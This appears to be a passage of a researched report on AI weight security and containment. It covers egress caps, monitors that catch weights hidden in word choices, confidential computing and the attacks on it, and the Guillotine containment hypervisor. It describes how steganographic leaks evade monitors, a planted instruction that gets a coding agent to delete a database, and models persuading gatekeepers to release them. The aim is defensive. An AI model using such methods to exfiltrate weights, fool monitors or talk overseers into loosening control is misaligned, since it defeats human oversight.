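The design also does not suit a public chatbot, since it forbids any system that outsiders can reach. It is meant for a company close to automating AI research, whose best model would be worth more for internal work than for sale. A company that still earned most of its money from customers would have to keep a less protected copy elsewhere or sell only weaker models.

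The draft treats a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems as a kind of insider. Many defences against state hackers would also restrict such a model, but this version adds none specifically for it. It also leaves two large problems open. Private companies may not be able to vet staff well enough to find a foreign agent, and nobody can reliably detect training data or prompts designed to corrupt a model. To reduce the second risk, the draft requires staff to hold outside data in a separate area for screening, but it acknowledges that the screening will miss skilled attacks.

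### The arithmetic of a bandwidth cap

The link out of the enclave needs a limit because the model has to produce answers. A cap on outbound data exploits the difference in size between those answers and the weights. If a model has *N* parameters stored at *b* bytes each, and the link carries *r* bits per second, copying the whole model takes

$$t = \frac{8Nb}{r}$$

seconds. One trillion parameters at one byte each make 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, the copy takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, so a thief who starts in the evening finishes before midnight. At 1 megabit per second it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

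Anthropic introduced preliminary egress bandwidth controls as part of ASL-3. These restrict how fast data can leave the environments that hold model weights, and security systems can block traffic when unusual volumes suggest a theft. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very difficult to finish extracting the weights before being noticed, even after breaking into many of the company's other systems. It described the controls as a step towards a possible air gap. The controls also forced its engineers to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which helped them detect other attacks.

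The SL5 draft asks for a stricter limit, built into the hardware. An attacker who has taken over every computer in the enclave still cannot send data faster than the hardware allows, even if nobody notices the attack. To save outbound capacity for useful work, the draft suggests combining results before they leave the enclave or removing the model's written reasoning from its answers. If the reasoning is removed, a safety monitor that reads it would have to run inside the enclave.

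Either kind of limit only delays theft. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish between thefts that finish before anyone can react, those that take days or weeks and give a security team the chance to step in, and those that take months or years, by which point the model may be out of date. Ninety-three days is plenty of time to investigate an alarm. If no alarm sounds, the thief gets a three-month-old model, which could still be valuable.

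### Compression, ordinary answers and stolen passwords

The 93-day figure assumes that the thief wants an exact copy. Storing each parameter in half a byte would shrink the model to 500 gigabytes and cut the time to 46 days. The copy would probably perform a little worse, but a thief might accept that. A cap should therefore be based on the smallest version worth stealing, not on the size of the original files.

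The limit also has to apply to the combined traffic on all outbound links. If an enclave had 100 links, each limited to 1 megabit per second, a thief who used all of them could copy a terabyte of weights in about 22 hours. Rinberg and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which 10,000 compromised servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. The encrypted disks that carry data between enclaves bypass the network cap, so the company has to rely on encryption and physical guards to protect them.

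Outbound limits are harder to apply to a busy public service. Rinberg and colleagues consider one that sends out about 1 TB of text a day, an average of roughly 93 megabits per second. A cap of 1 megabit per second would block almost all of its answers, while a cap high enough to let them through would also let a thief send out a 1 TB model in about a day. The SL5 draft assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and calls for other controls where they aren't.

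A cap on outbound data does not prevent the theft of small secrets. A 16-character password is 128 bits, which a link at 1 megabit per second carries in about an eighth of a millisecond. If that password opens a storage system outside the capped area, the thief can copy its contents at full speed. Anthropic's rule that a second person must approve access to weights helps here, because one stolen password is no longer enough to get them.

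The most valuable small secrets may be ideas about how to build better models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level scale to this know-how and lists 44 ways to steal it. A company can gather its weights in one place, but its know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Some of it can be passed on in a short conversation or read from a screen at a glance.

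### Checking answers for hidden weights

An operator can try to check a model's answers for hidden weights, but filters that look for long strings of numbers catch only clumsy attempts. A compromised server could hide the data in its choice of words. Where "large" and "big" would both fit in a sentence, for example, it could write "large" to send a 0 and "big" to send a 1. The text still reads normally, and an accomplice who asked the question can recover the bits from the reply.

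Rinberg and colleagues found a way to limit this. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the server uses those probabilities to pick one at random. Computers usually generate this randomness from a starting number called a seed, so a second server with the same model, prompt and seed should pick the same token. The operator logs every exchange, reruns a random sample on a trusted server and looks for tokens that differ. The check takes less computation than generating the original answer, because the trusted server can process the whole text in one pass instead of token by token.

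Honest servers do not always produce the same tokens, however, because GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding slightly. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is chosen. The trusted server therefore estimates how likely each observed token is given these rounding differences, and flags the unlikely ones.

The check limits how much an attacker can send without being flagged. If it would accept any of *k* tokens at a given position, the attacker's choice among them conveys at most log₂ *k* bits, which is zero for one token and one bit for two. In the experiments, rounding left more than one acceptable token at only about 2% of positions. If each of those positions had two acceptable tokens, an attacker could send an average of about 0.02 bits per token.

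The researchers tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they reduced the amount of data an attacker could send out to less than 0.5% of the unprotected amount. Stealing a 1 TB model from a service with 1 TB of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of one. The abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 1%, but the main text gives 0.01%. A service that generates billions of tokens could have up to 100 times as many false alarms to check at the higher rate.

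The bound holds even if the attacker controls the server that runs the model and sends the model prompts. It assumes that the attacker cannot control the trusted server, alter the logs, learn which answers the operator will check or use a side channel, such as the timing of replies. It also assumes that every outgoing message belongs to a logged request. The trusted server needs its own copy of the weights, so the operator has one more machine to defend, although it can be slower and much more isolated than the servers that customers use. If the model reveals secrets as part of its normal behaviour, a rerun will reproduce the same answer and will not detect the leak.

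### An attacker who leaks slowly

Rinberg and colleagues scored individual tokens and left operators to decide how much suspicious text should trigger an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested a simple rule that raises an alarm at the first token in the most dangerous category. Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, co-wrote both papers.

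The alarm rule missed every attack on all four models tested when the attacker did not know the seed, and it raised a false alarm on every series of honest answers. The rule classed a token as dangerous only if it was both hard to explain by noise and outside the model's top choices. The attacker always chose from the top tokens, so the rule never labelled its changes worse than suspicious. Honest sampling occasionally picks an unlikely token, and a rounding difference at that point was enough to trigger the alarm. These failures come from the alarm rule used in the newer paper, not from the limit that Rinberg and colleagues calculated.

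Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead gathered weak evidence over many answers. Their monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by

$$1 + \lambda(A - q).$$

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch that rounding is unlikely to explain, and 0 otherwise. *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ controls how strongly the monitor reacts. Suppose *q* is 0.1 and λ is 5. An answer with a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. If one honest answer in ten has a mismatch, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so honest traffic does not raise the score on average. An attacker who causes mismatches more often pushes the score up.

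The real monitor adjusts λ as it runs and averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of a hard-to-explain mismatch. It raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. A theorem from probability guarantees that honest traffic has at most a 1% chance of causing an alarm, however long the monitor runs. That 1% includes the chance of a bad estimate of *q*. The guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and serving software resemble those used to estimate *q*, so *q* may need to be measured again after a software update or a change in what customers ask.

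In the tests, the monitor caught every attacker who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. Attackers who knew the seed were harder to catch because they could limit their changes to places where two tokens were nearly tied, which is where ordinary rounding errors also change the output. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor still caught every attack at 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught none within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token. That model produces more suspicious-looking mismatches even without an attack, so an attacker's changes are harder to distinguish.

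At 0.030 bits per token, stealing a whole model is still very slow. If each token takes up about four bytes of text, the service that sends out 1 TB a day would need almost three years to leak a 1 TB model. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,500 tokens, or some 6,000 words of ordinary answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that their method does not stop such leaks. An operator can keep keys and passwords off the servers that run the model, but those servers also handle customers' private prompts, which can be short enough to leak in the same way.

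## Confidential computing and who can see inside

A company can encrypt weights in storage and while they travel over a network, but it has to decrypt them to run the model. During the calculation, the weights and the customer's prompt are readable in memory, and anyone who controls the machine could copy them. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) judges them too immature for AI models. (Pattern Labs is now called Irregular.)

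Confidential computing runs code in hardware-protected memory that the machine's operator is not meant to read. The processor blocks even the operating system and the hypervisor from this memory. Engineers call the protected area an enclave or a trusted execution environment. This kind of enclave is inside a single machine, whereas the "weight enclaves" in the SL5 draft are parts of a network.

### How weights reach protected memory

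The model's owner first encrypts the weights and leaves the encrypted file in ordinary storage. The key goes to a key service, a separate system that releases keys under fixed rules. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, loading then works like this:

1. The host starts a small program in the enclave. The hardware measures the code, which means that it computes a fingerprint of the program and the software beneath it. Changing any part of the code changes the fingerprint.
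2. The program creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, and keeps the private key inside the enclave.
3. The hardware signs an attestation, a statement that contains the fingerprint and the public key.
4. The host forwards the attestation to the key service, which checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs.
5. If both are correct, the key service encrypts the weight key with the enclave's public key and sends it back. The host carries this message but cannot read it.
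6. The program recovers the weight key with its private key and decrypts the weights inside the enclave.

The public key ties the attestation to one enclave. Without it, a thief could forward someone else's genuine attestation and receive the key that decrypts the model weights.

Anyone who can change the key service's rules can get the weights. If the service belongs to a cloud provider, for example, an intruder with the model owner's administrator account could add a rule that lets them decrypt the weights anywhere. An owner who retires an enclave program because of a flaw must also remove its fingerprint from the approved list, or an attacker could start the old version and exploit it. At SL4 and SL5, RAND's two highest levels, the key must never leave protected memory, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the key service has to run in an enclave too.

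A matching fingerprint proves only which program is running. To know that the program doesn't leak anything, someone has to read its source code and confirm that this source produces the same fingerprint. The parties can confirm the match by each building the program independently and comparing the results.

GPUs have their own memory, so the protection has to cover them as well. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested a server that combines an Intel processor with NVIDIA's B200 GPUs. The processor's TDX feature protects a whole virtual machine, and the GPUs start in their own confidential mode. Anyone who wants to rely on the server checks attestations from both the processor and the GPUs. Data leaves the processor's protected memory encrypted, and the links between GPUs are encrypted too.

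Some accelerators have no confidential mode. An operator can still attach one to the processor's enclave, but the data crosses between them unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight".

### The effect on speed

Asad and Grunseid of the company Confidential.ai ran the same models on the same server with and without confidential computing. A well-configured service lost about 1–3% of its throughput, while standard software lost 30–40%. The loss came from communication rather than arithmetic, because each instruction to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer over the encrypted channel. A test program that imitated a language model sent about 181 instructions per generation step and ran 2.4 times slower. When the program recorded the instructions and sent them as one batch, the slowdown fell to 4%. Standard software also lost time by waiting for each result to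 return before preparing the next step.

With confidential computing enabled, training on eight GPUs took about 10–13% longer, or 24% longer when it used a more compact number format. The GPUs constantly exchange data during training, and software changes can't eliminate the time needed to encrypt it.

Tests of the older H100 give different estimates of how much confidential computing slows it. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran two models on a rented machine. Compared with normal runs, answers took 22% and 28% longer to begin, and throughput fell by about 15% and 17%. (They report throughput losses of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower result.) Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a loss of 4–8% on the same type of GPU. A research prototype in Hazy Research's *Mind the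 Trust Gap* (2025) added less than 1% to the delay for a larger model with long prompts.

Long prompts and large batches usually reduce the performance loss because the GPU spends more of its time computing, and *EnclaveX* (2026) also found this on the H200. But Wang and colleagues found a greater loss in the larger of the two models they tested, so operators have to measure the loss on their own services. Asad and Grunseid did not test models spread over several machines. Confidential mode blocks the direct route between a GPU's memory and the network, so the largest models, which run across several machines, may lose more performance than these figures suggest.

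### Apple's design and Anthropic's

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service, launched in 2024, for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. The service protects the user's request and the answer from everyone else, including Apple's administrators. None of its five core requirements is about keeping the model's weights secret.

The user's device encrypts a request so that only certain servers can read it, and the device accepts only servers whose attested software appears in a public log. Apple publishes that software so outside researchers can look for flaws. The servers have no remote login for administrators. They create a new storage key at every restart, which makes data stored earlier unreadable.

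Apple also assumes that a skilled attacker might get physical access to a server. It photographs the components in high resolution before sealing each machine, and checks them again at the data centre. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address, and the system that assigns servers doesn't receive the user's identity. An attacker who took over one server could therefore read a small share of all requests but could not select a particular person's.

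Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) pointed out that a service can keep a promise to retain nothing when its model only answers requests, but not if it also uses those requests for training.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the service's extension to Google's data centres, which use Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple keeps a tamper-evident list of every Google machine in the service. For components that could leak user data, it requires attestation based on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so one vendor's failure should not be enough to fool a user's device. Apple planned to phase in all the protections during a summer preview.

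Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a system that protects weights as well as prompts. Most software on the model's server changes frequently, so Anthropic treats it as untrusted. Only a small loader, in a separate virtual machine, can decrypt the weights. The loader accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed and a secure build server has signed. Neither an intruder who takes over the rest of the server nor an employee who works on it can read the weights.

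Anthropic's design is less strict about prompts than Apple's, because another Anthropic server decrypts each prompt to prepare it for the model and then encrypts it again. The design also relies on cloud providers to secure the building and the hypervisor, because Anthropic found that the features for sharing encrypted memory with accelerators were not yet well established. The weights are therefore safer from intruders in Anthropic's own systems than from a dishonest provider. Anthropic described the design as early research and made no promise about products.

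Cohere's *Security Model* describes a commercial service with a similar aim to Apple's. The service is meant to hide prompts and answers even from the operator of the underlying infrastructure.

### Protecting the host from the model

An enclave limits what the host can do to the code inside, but not what a model can do through its tools. Sandboxes, network rules and narrow credentials limit the model's actions.

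Suppose a company runs the model behind its coding agent in an enclave. The key service has checked the attestation and released the weights to the approved program. A programmer asks the agent to fix a failing test, and the agent reads a file that contains a planted instruction. The model responds with a command to delete the customer database. The harness outside the enclave uses a valid credential to run the command, which deletes the database.

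The enclave worked correctly throughout. Nobody copied the weights or read the prompt, and the attestation correctly identified the running program as the approved one. That program runs the model's calculations and returns text. Its fingerprint cannot show what the model will write in response to a particular prompt, even if the fingerprint also covers the weights. A credential without delete permission would have prevented the database from being deleted, with or without an enclave.

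A hypervisor makes it harder for code inside a virtual machine to reach the host. Protected and ordinary virtual machines both have this barrier, and encrypting the memory does not strengthen it.

Confidential computing does help against one kind of misbehaviour. If an agent escapes its sandbox and takes over the host's kernel, it should still be unable to read weights in protected memory on that machine.

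### Attacks on protected memory

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that require attaching a small device to a server's memory. A fourth, published in 2026, requires only control of the host.

| Attack | Access needed | Protection affected | What the attacker could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access to a server with DDR4 memory | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Reading and changing protected memory |
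| WireTap (2025) | Physical access to a server with DDR4 memory | Intel SGX | Secrets, including attestation keys |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access to a server with newer DDR5 memory, and control of its kernel | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and indirectly NVIDIA's GPU protection | Secrets, including attestation keys |
| TDXRay (2026) | Control of the host | Intel TDX | Clues about data, from memory activity |

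The physical attacks were cheap. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says the device for the attack cost less than 50 euros. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of Battering RAM and WireTap at $50 to $1,000. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) includes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack.

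*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same weakness. Until the key changes, the processors encrypt identical data at the same memory address in the same way, so an observer can learn something from the encrypted data without the key.

The theft of an attestation key is especially serious for weights because the thief could sign a false attestation for an unprotected computer. The signature would be valid and the fingerprint approved, so the key service would release the weight key. SecurityWeek reported that keys taken with TEE.fail could also be used to compromise NVIDIA's system, so that AI workloads ran without protection. One badly guarded server might therefore endanger weights stored elsewhere, unless the key service also checks which machine sent the request.

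The chipmakers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel said that WireTap and Battering RAM fell outside the protection its memory encryption offers, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position on the newer attack. Neither Intel nor AMD planned to release mitigations for TEE.fail, according to SC Media. A real fix would require new encryption circuits in the processor. *TEE Anchor* notes that an earlier Intel design for consumer computers resisted this kind of attack by varying the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance. *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic as of 2026.

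The chipmakers' reply is consistent with their documentation, but it leaves out the cloud provider, which has easy physical access to its own servers and is one of the parties confidential computing is supposed to keep out. The reply also conflicts with SL4 and SL5, which require protected memory to resist physical attacks. A company that owns and guards its data centre can make up for the weakness with locks, cameras and staff checks, but one that rents servers has to trust the provider to do so.

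*TEE Anchor* proposes that each machine have an organisation's endorsement as well as the chipmaker's signature. A stolen key would then not be enough, because the thief's computer would lack the endorsement. Apple's list of Google machines could serve a similar purpose. Neither measure would stop an employee from tampering with an approved machine.

Researchers at the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google reported an attack that requires no device, in which a malicious host infers sensitive data from a protected virtual machine by observing its use of shared hardware, such as the processor's cache. In *TDXRay* (2026), Intel replied that programs inside the virtual machine can prevent this by following Intel's guidance on side channels, which leaves the defence to whoever writes those programs.

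### Memory the operator cannot inspect

If a machine's operator cannot read an enclave's memory, they also cannot inspect it for signs that the model is misbehaving. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list disabled debugging tools among the basic properties of an enclave, because a tool that can follow a program's execution can also reveal its data. Similarly, when Asad and Grunseid measured performance, NVIDIA's tracing tool switched off its GPU functions in protected mode. Claude Cowork's virtual machine caused a milder version of the problem by hiding the agent's activity from companies' security software.

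*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists as a benefit that neither the provider nor anyone with a subpoena can obtain a user's queries. Patients and lawyers may want this secrecy, but it would also protect a user who is planning an attack and make it harder for the provider to find out why an agent broke into another company's network. The essay estimates a roughly 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027.

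The conflict is smaller if a company hides only the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the secrecy of weights and the secrecy of prompts as independent goals. A company can keep the weights in an enclave and still log every prompt, answer and tool request outside it, losing mainly the ability to examine the model's internal calculations while it runs. If the company also hides the prompts, it can see little more than the timing, size and destination of messages. Detecting abuse then has to rely on this metadata and on monitoring the host, according to an entry about Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp on the anonymous wiki sysdesign-wiki.

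One possible answer is to put the monitor inside the enclave, where it can read the conversation and block dangerous requests. The attestation would cover the monitor's code, so users could check what it looks for and what it may report. Anthropic has suggested that its loader might run the model only on requests that a safety classifier has signed. An intruder who controlled the rest of the server could not then bypass the classifier, as long as its signing key was also out of reach.

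The difficulty is deciding what the monitor may send out. If it reports only that a conversation looked dangerous, staff cannot tell a real threat from a mistake. On a service with a million conversations a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 false alarms a day that nobody could investigate. If the monitor sends out the text, staff can investigate, but the conversation is no longer secret. A compromise would be to release only flagged conversations, under a rule that users can read in the published code, but publishing the rule would also help attackers learn how to avoid being flagged.

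Apple lets its servers send out only logs and metrics that staff have specified and audited in advance. This works for counting errors or measuring load, but it may fail when a model misbehaves in a way nobody anticipated. Staff can't start collecting a new kind of evidence during an incident without first approving and publishing new software.

The monitor also needs protection from the model. If both run in one enclave, an agent that takes over the enclave's kernel can switch the monitor off. The Airlock design avoids this by giving the monitor its own protected virtual machine, although the monitor there sees only the agent's requests, not its memory.

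The operator keeps some control even when it cannot see inside the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key service and, for particularly risky models, keeping the service offline except when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights. While the service is offline, someone who secretly tries to start another copy of the model cannot get a key. A copy that already has its weights in memory would keep running, but the host can still cut its network connection or turn off the machine. The operator would have to make those decisions from what it can observe outside the enclave. The Guillotine hypervisor, by contrast, lets the operator inspect the model's memory directly.

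## Guillotine, a hypervisor designed for a hostile model

Guillotine is a proposed hypervisor for containing a model that may be trying to escape. It builds on the older idea of keeping an advanced AI in a "box" of sealed hardware with a single channel to its makers, who would release it only once they were convinced it was safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, objected that a system much cleverer than a person might persuade its makers to let it out, without having to defeat the hardware.

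In 2002 Yudkowsky tested this by playing the AI himself, in private text chats of at least two hours with people who were sure they would refuse. He promised the first "gatekeeper" $10 and the second $20 if they kept him in, and both let him out. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reported playing three more games for stakes in the thousands of dollars, winning one and losing two. The players kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can check which arguments worked. Yudkowsky called the first results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The games suggest that talk alone can sometimes persuade someone who was sure they would refuse, but five games between humans can't show how often an AI would succeed.

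One response is to limit communication with the model. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, proposed a protocol in which people would ask only questions with two equally likely answers that they could also work out themselves. A single yes or no leaves little room for persuasion or for useful work. *The AI containment problem*, an IAI essay on such proposals, describes secure long-term confinement as unlikely and presents the proposals as, at best, a way to gain researchers some time. The philosopher David Chalmers, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), thought a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless".

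Most contributions to this debate do not describe the box itself. Even *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025), which relies on several boxed systems, leaves the hardware and the defences against leaks to others. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) offered guidelines for sandbox software, covering leaks, social engineering and cyberattacks from inside. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) goes beyond software to processors, cables and law. It presents a design, without a prototype or measurements, for containing a finished model that answers requests. It does not cover models still in training.

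### Separate cores and separate memory

An ordinary hypervisor runs on the same processor cores as its guests, so a guest may learn about the hypervisor through shared caches and other side channels. Guillotine runs the model's code and the hypervisor on separate sets of cores, called model cores and hypervisor cores. Each set has its own memory and caches, and no wire connects the model cores to the hypervisor's memory.

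```
model cores  <--->  shared memory  <--->  hypervisor cores  <--->  GPUs, disks,
(own memory)        for requests          (own memory)             network
```

The hypervisor cores control the model cores over a separate private connection. They can pause a model core, read or change its memory, run it one instruction at a time, clear its caches or switch it off. Confidential computing hides memory from the machine's operator, but Guillotine lets the operator inspect the model's side and hides the operator's side from the model.

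The hypervisor also prevents the model from changing its own program. Computers divide memory into pages, and a processor runs instructions only from pages marked as executable. Once the model has loaded, its cores cannot create new executable pages or write to existing ones. Mickens and colleagues intend this to stop a model from improving itself by adding code.

The lock is weaker than it sounds because an interpreter, such as Python's, reads a program as data and runs it without needing a new executable page. An operator would therefore have to keep interpreters off the model cores. A language model's behaviour also depends mostly on its weights, which are data. Mickens and colleagues mention protecting the pages that hold weights as well, but give few details.

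### Monitored ports and a small hypervisor

The model can reach a device only through a port, which is a permission to use one particular device. A request takes three steps:

1. A model core writes the request into the shared memory and alerts a hypervisor core.
2. The hypervisor core examines the request and, if it is reasonable, operates the device itself.
3. The hypervisor core puts the result in the shared memory and alerts the model core.

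The hardware limits how often model cores can send alerts, so they can't overwhelm the hypervisor with them. GPUs also count as devices, which means the model's own calculations go through a port.

Because the model has its own cores and memory, the hypervisor does not have to divide them among guests. Mickens and colleagues want the hypervisor to be small enough for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. They point to seL4 and mC2, two earlier systems with such proofs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also considers a verified lightweight hypervisor possible for AI workloads. A proof of the software would still depend on the chip working as described.

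Administrators use a computer called the control console to load the hypervisor and the model. The console first checks an attestation that the hardware and hypervisor are genuine. The console and the hypervisor cores then exchange regular signals called heartbeats. If either side stops receiving them, the system shuts down, so cutting the console's cable would not free the model. An ordinary cable fault would also take the service offline.

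People have to inspect the machine periodically for tampering and for equipment that shouldn't be there, because the model might persuade a technician to add hardware.

A Guillotine hypervisor identifies itself with a certificate from an AI regulator, so that the computer at the other end can treat its traffic as suspect. Guillotine hypervisors refuse to connect to each other, which is meant to stop models from improving one another. This rule blocks only direct connections, so two models that can both write to a public website could still leave messages there, as OpenAI's agents did on public wikis.

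### Six isolation levels

Guillotine's response to a suspected problem can range from extra logging to the destruction of the building's equipment.

| Level | What happens | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard | The model uses its ports under normal monitoring | Not needed |
| 2. Probation | The hypervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or logs more | Change the settings |
| 3. Severed | The model loses all ports, but its cores stay on for inspection | Restore the ports |
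| 4. Offline | All cores lose power, and machinery disconnects the network and power cables | Reconnect and restart |
| 5. Decapitation | As offline, but the machinery damages the cables | Replace the cables by hand |
| 6. Immolation | Fire, flooding or electromagnetic pulses destroy the cores, cables and cooling | Build a new installation |

The severed level is useful for an investigation because staff can still read the model's memory, which ordinarily would be lost if the power went off. They can also feed the model simulated inputs and watch its response. Decapitation delays a restart, because somebody who has been talked into restarting the model must first get and install new cables.

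Destroying a data centre does not destroy a model if its owner keeps a copy of the weights elsewhere, as most owners would. Immolation is mainly useful for stopping a model that still controls the machines after every other measure has failed.

Physical kill switches also have to act before the harm spreads. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers it fairly straightforward to shut down an AI while it is confined to data centres, but warns that tracking down one that has spread could be effectively impossible. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the argument for an off switch depends on people being able to recognise the danger in time, locate it and interrupt it without causing something worse. Cutting the power would also shut down a hospital system in the same building, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*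 (2025) recommends keeping important non-AI computing out of such data centres.

### The vote of seven administrators

To guard against persuasion, Guillotine divides authority over its control console among seven administrators. At least five must agree to relax the isolation level, and at least three must agree to tighten it. A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds secret keys, enforces the five-vote rule.

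Suppose a model has persuaded, bribed or threatened *c* of the seven. Those *c* can relax isolation if *c* is at least 5. The remaining 7 − *c* can tighten it if they number at least 3, that is, if *c* is at most 4.

| Corrupted administrators | Can they relax isolation? | Can the others tighten it? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | Yes, with one vote to spare |
| 4 | No | Yes, if all three agree |
| 5 | Yes | No, only two remain |

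Relaxing isolation takes five of the seven administrators' votes, and tightening it takes three. Four corrupted administrators therefore cannot relax isolation or stop the other three from tightening it. Five can relax it, and can also block tightening because only two other administrators remain.

This assumes that every honest administrator is available. If four administrators are corrupted and one of the other three is asleep, the remaining two can't tighten isolation. The hypervisor could still tighten it, because it may raise the isolation level without a vote, though never lower it. But if five administrators are corrupted, they can vote to undo most of what the hypervisor does.

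The low threshold for tightening also carries a risk. Mickens and colleagues set no higher threshold for the destructive levels, so three administrators could order the data centre burned. A blackmailer or a hostile state might want that, though it might not help a model. A higher threshold for levels 5 and 6 would reduce this danger but slow the response in a real emergency.

The vote gives more protection if the administrators fail independently. If a model had a 20% chance of persuading each administrator, and they decided independently, it would persuade five or more about 0.5% of the time. If they all responded to its argument the same way, the chance would be 20%, the same as with a single gatekeeper. Yudkowsky listed a committee of gatekeepers as a possible variant of his game, but said he didn't have time to run it.

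### The misbehaviour detector

The levels are useful only if something detects that the model is misbehaving. Mickens and colleagues assume a detector that uses the hypervisor's observations to decide this. They treat it as a black box but include it in the trusted computing base, so a detector that misses an attack breaks the guarantee even if every other part works.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues use the theory of computation to argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that no detector can always tell whether a program will cause harm. A program that runs another program to the end and then does something harmful will cause harm only if the other program finishes. A perfect detector could therefore tell whether any program finishes, which mathematicians have proved no general method can do.

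The proof applies to a detector that must judge arbitrary programs and never be wrong. It doesn't rule out a detector that works well on one model, or one that stops anything it can't confirm is safe. The latter would raise more false alarms, which matter little if the response is probation but a great deal if it is to cut the cables.

Mickens and colleagues reply that their hypervisor can support several existing methods. It can check prompts for suspicious requests and answers for dangerous content. It can also examine the model's internal calculations as they run, and alter them or stop the answer. They expect the best method to vary between models, and they acknowledge that defining rogue behaviour is itself difficult. Guillotine gives the detector full access to the evidence from a place the model is not supposed to reach, but it does not improve the detector's judgements.

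### Speed, scale and useful output

No processor on sale has Guillotine's separate cores, though some parts of the design resemble existing products. Apple already locks executable memory in a similar way, and the secure processor in its iPhones filters incoming alerts. Mickens and colleagues say that leaving out the usual virtualisation features would make a model core simpler.

The GPU port could slow the whole system down. Judging by the slowdown Asad and Grunseid measured, each step of their test program, which sends the GPU about 181 instructions, took about 1.5 milliseconds without confidential computing. In tests of Airlock, which puts an agent's supervisor in its own protected virtual machine, Abdollahi and colleagues measured 9.9 microseconds for a signal and its reply between two virtual machines, or 38.5 if the signals went through the host. If each of the 181 instructions waited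 for one such exchange, a step would take an extra 1.8 to 7 milliseconds. This estimate is rough because the hardware differs in each case, and it leaves out the time the hypervisor would need to examine each request.

A Guillotine hypervisor could reduce the delay by using recorded batches, as Asad and Grunseid did. It would check each batch once and then replay it, which would give it fewer chances to intervene during a calculation.

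Scale is a harder problem. Mickens and colleagues describe the cores of a single machine, but a large model can run across many machines, and training can use thousands of chips. GPUs in such a group exchange intermediate results over fast direct links. Sending every exchange through a hypervisor core would add to the delay already described, but if the GPUs kept their direct links, some traffic would bypass the hypervisor. The rule that Guillotine hypervisors refuse connections from one another would also stop two machines from running one model together. The rule would need an exception for machines in the same group, or one hypervisor would have to supervise them all.

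A model must also send out answers to be useful. At the standard level, Guillotine lets them through unless its checks flag them, so a harmful plan in ordinary prose could still reach a user. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers systems that only answer questions safer than AIs that can act, but warns that people could still be manipulated by them or become dependent on them. The vote protects the seven administrators' decisions, but not other people who read the model's answers.

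Guillotine's design also calls for keeping its implementation secret from the model, but regulators would need specifications detailed enough to enforce. If published, those specifications could end up in a later model's training data. A verified hypervisor should withstand an attacker who knows its code, so secrecy would only be extra protection for the software. It would matter more for any hardware flaws that the proof doesn't cover.

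Mickens and colleagues accept that their argument is speculative, because the models they worry about did not exist when they wrote. They compare it with early warnings about climate change and social media, and say computer scientists should not wait for the harm before acting. In *Rethinking AI Hypervisors for Modern ML Workloads*, the security company Edera called Guillotine's containment methods extreme, but thought the paper raised important questions about hypervisor design.

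### Rival designs that use existing hardware

By late 2026 several groups had put the guard on separate or protected hardware without designing a new kind of processor.

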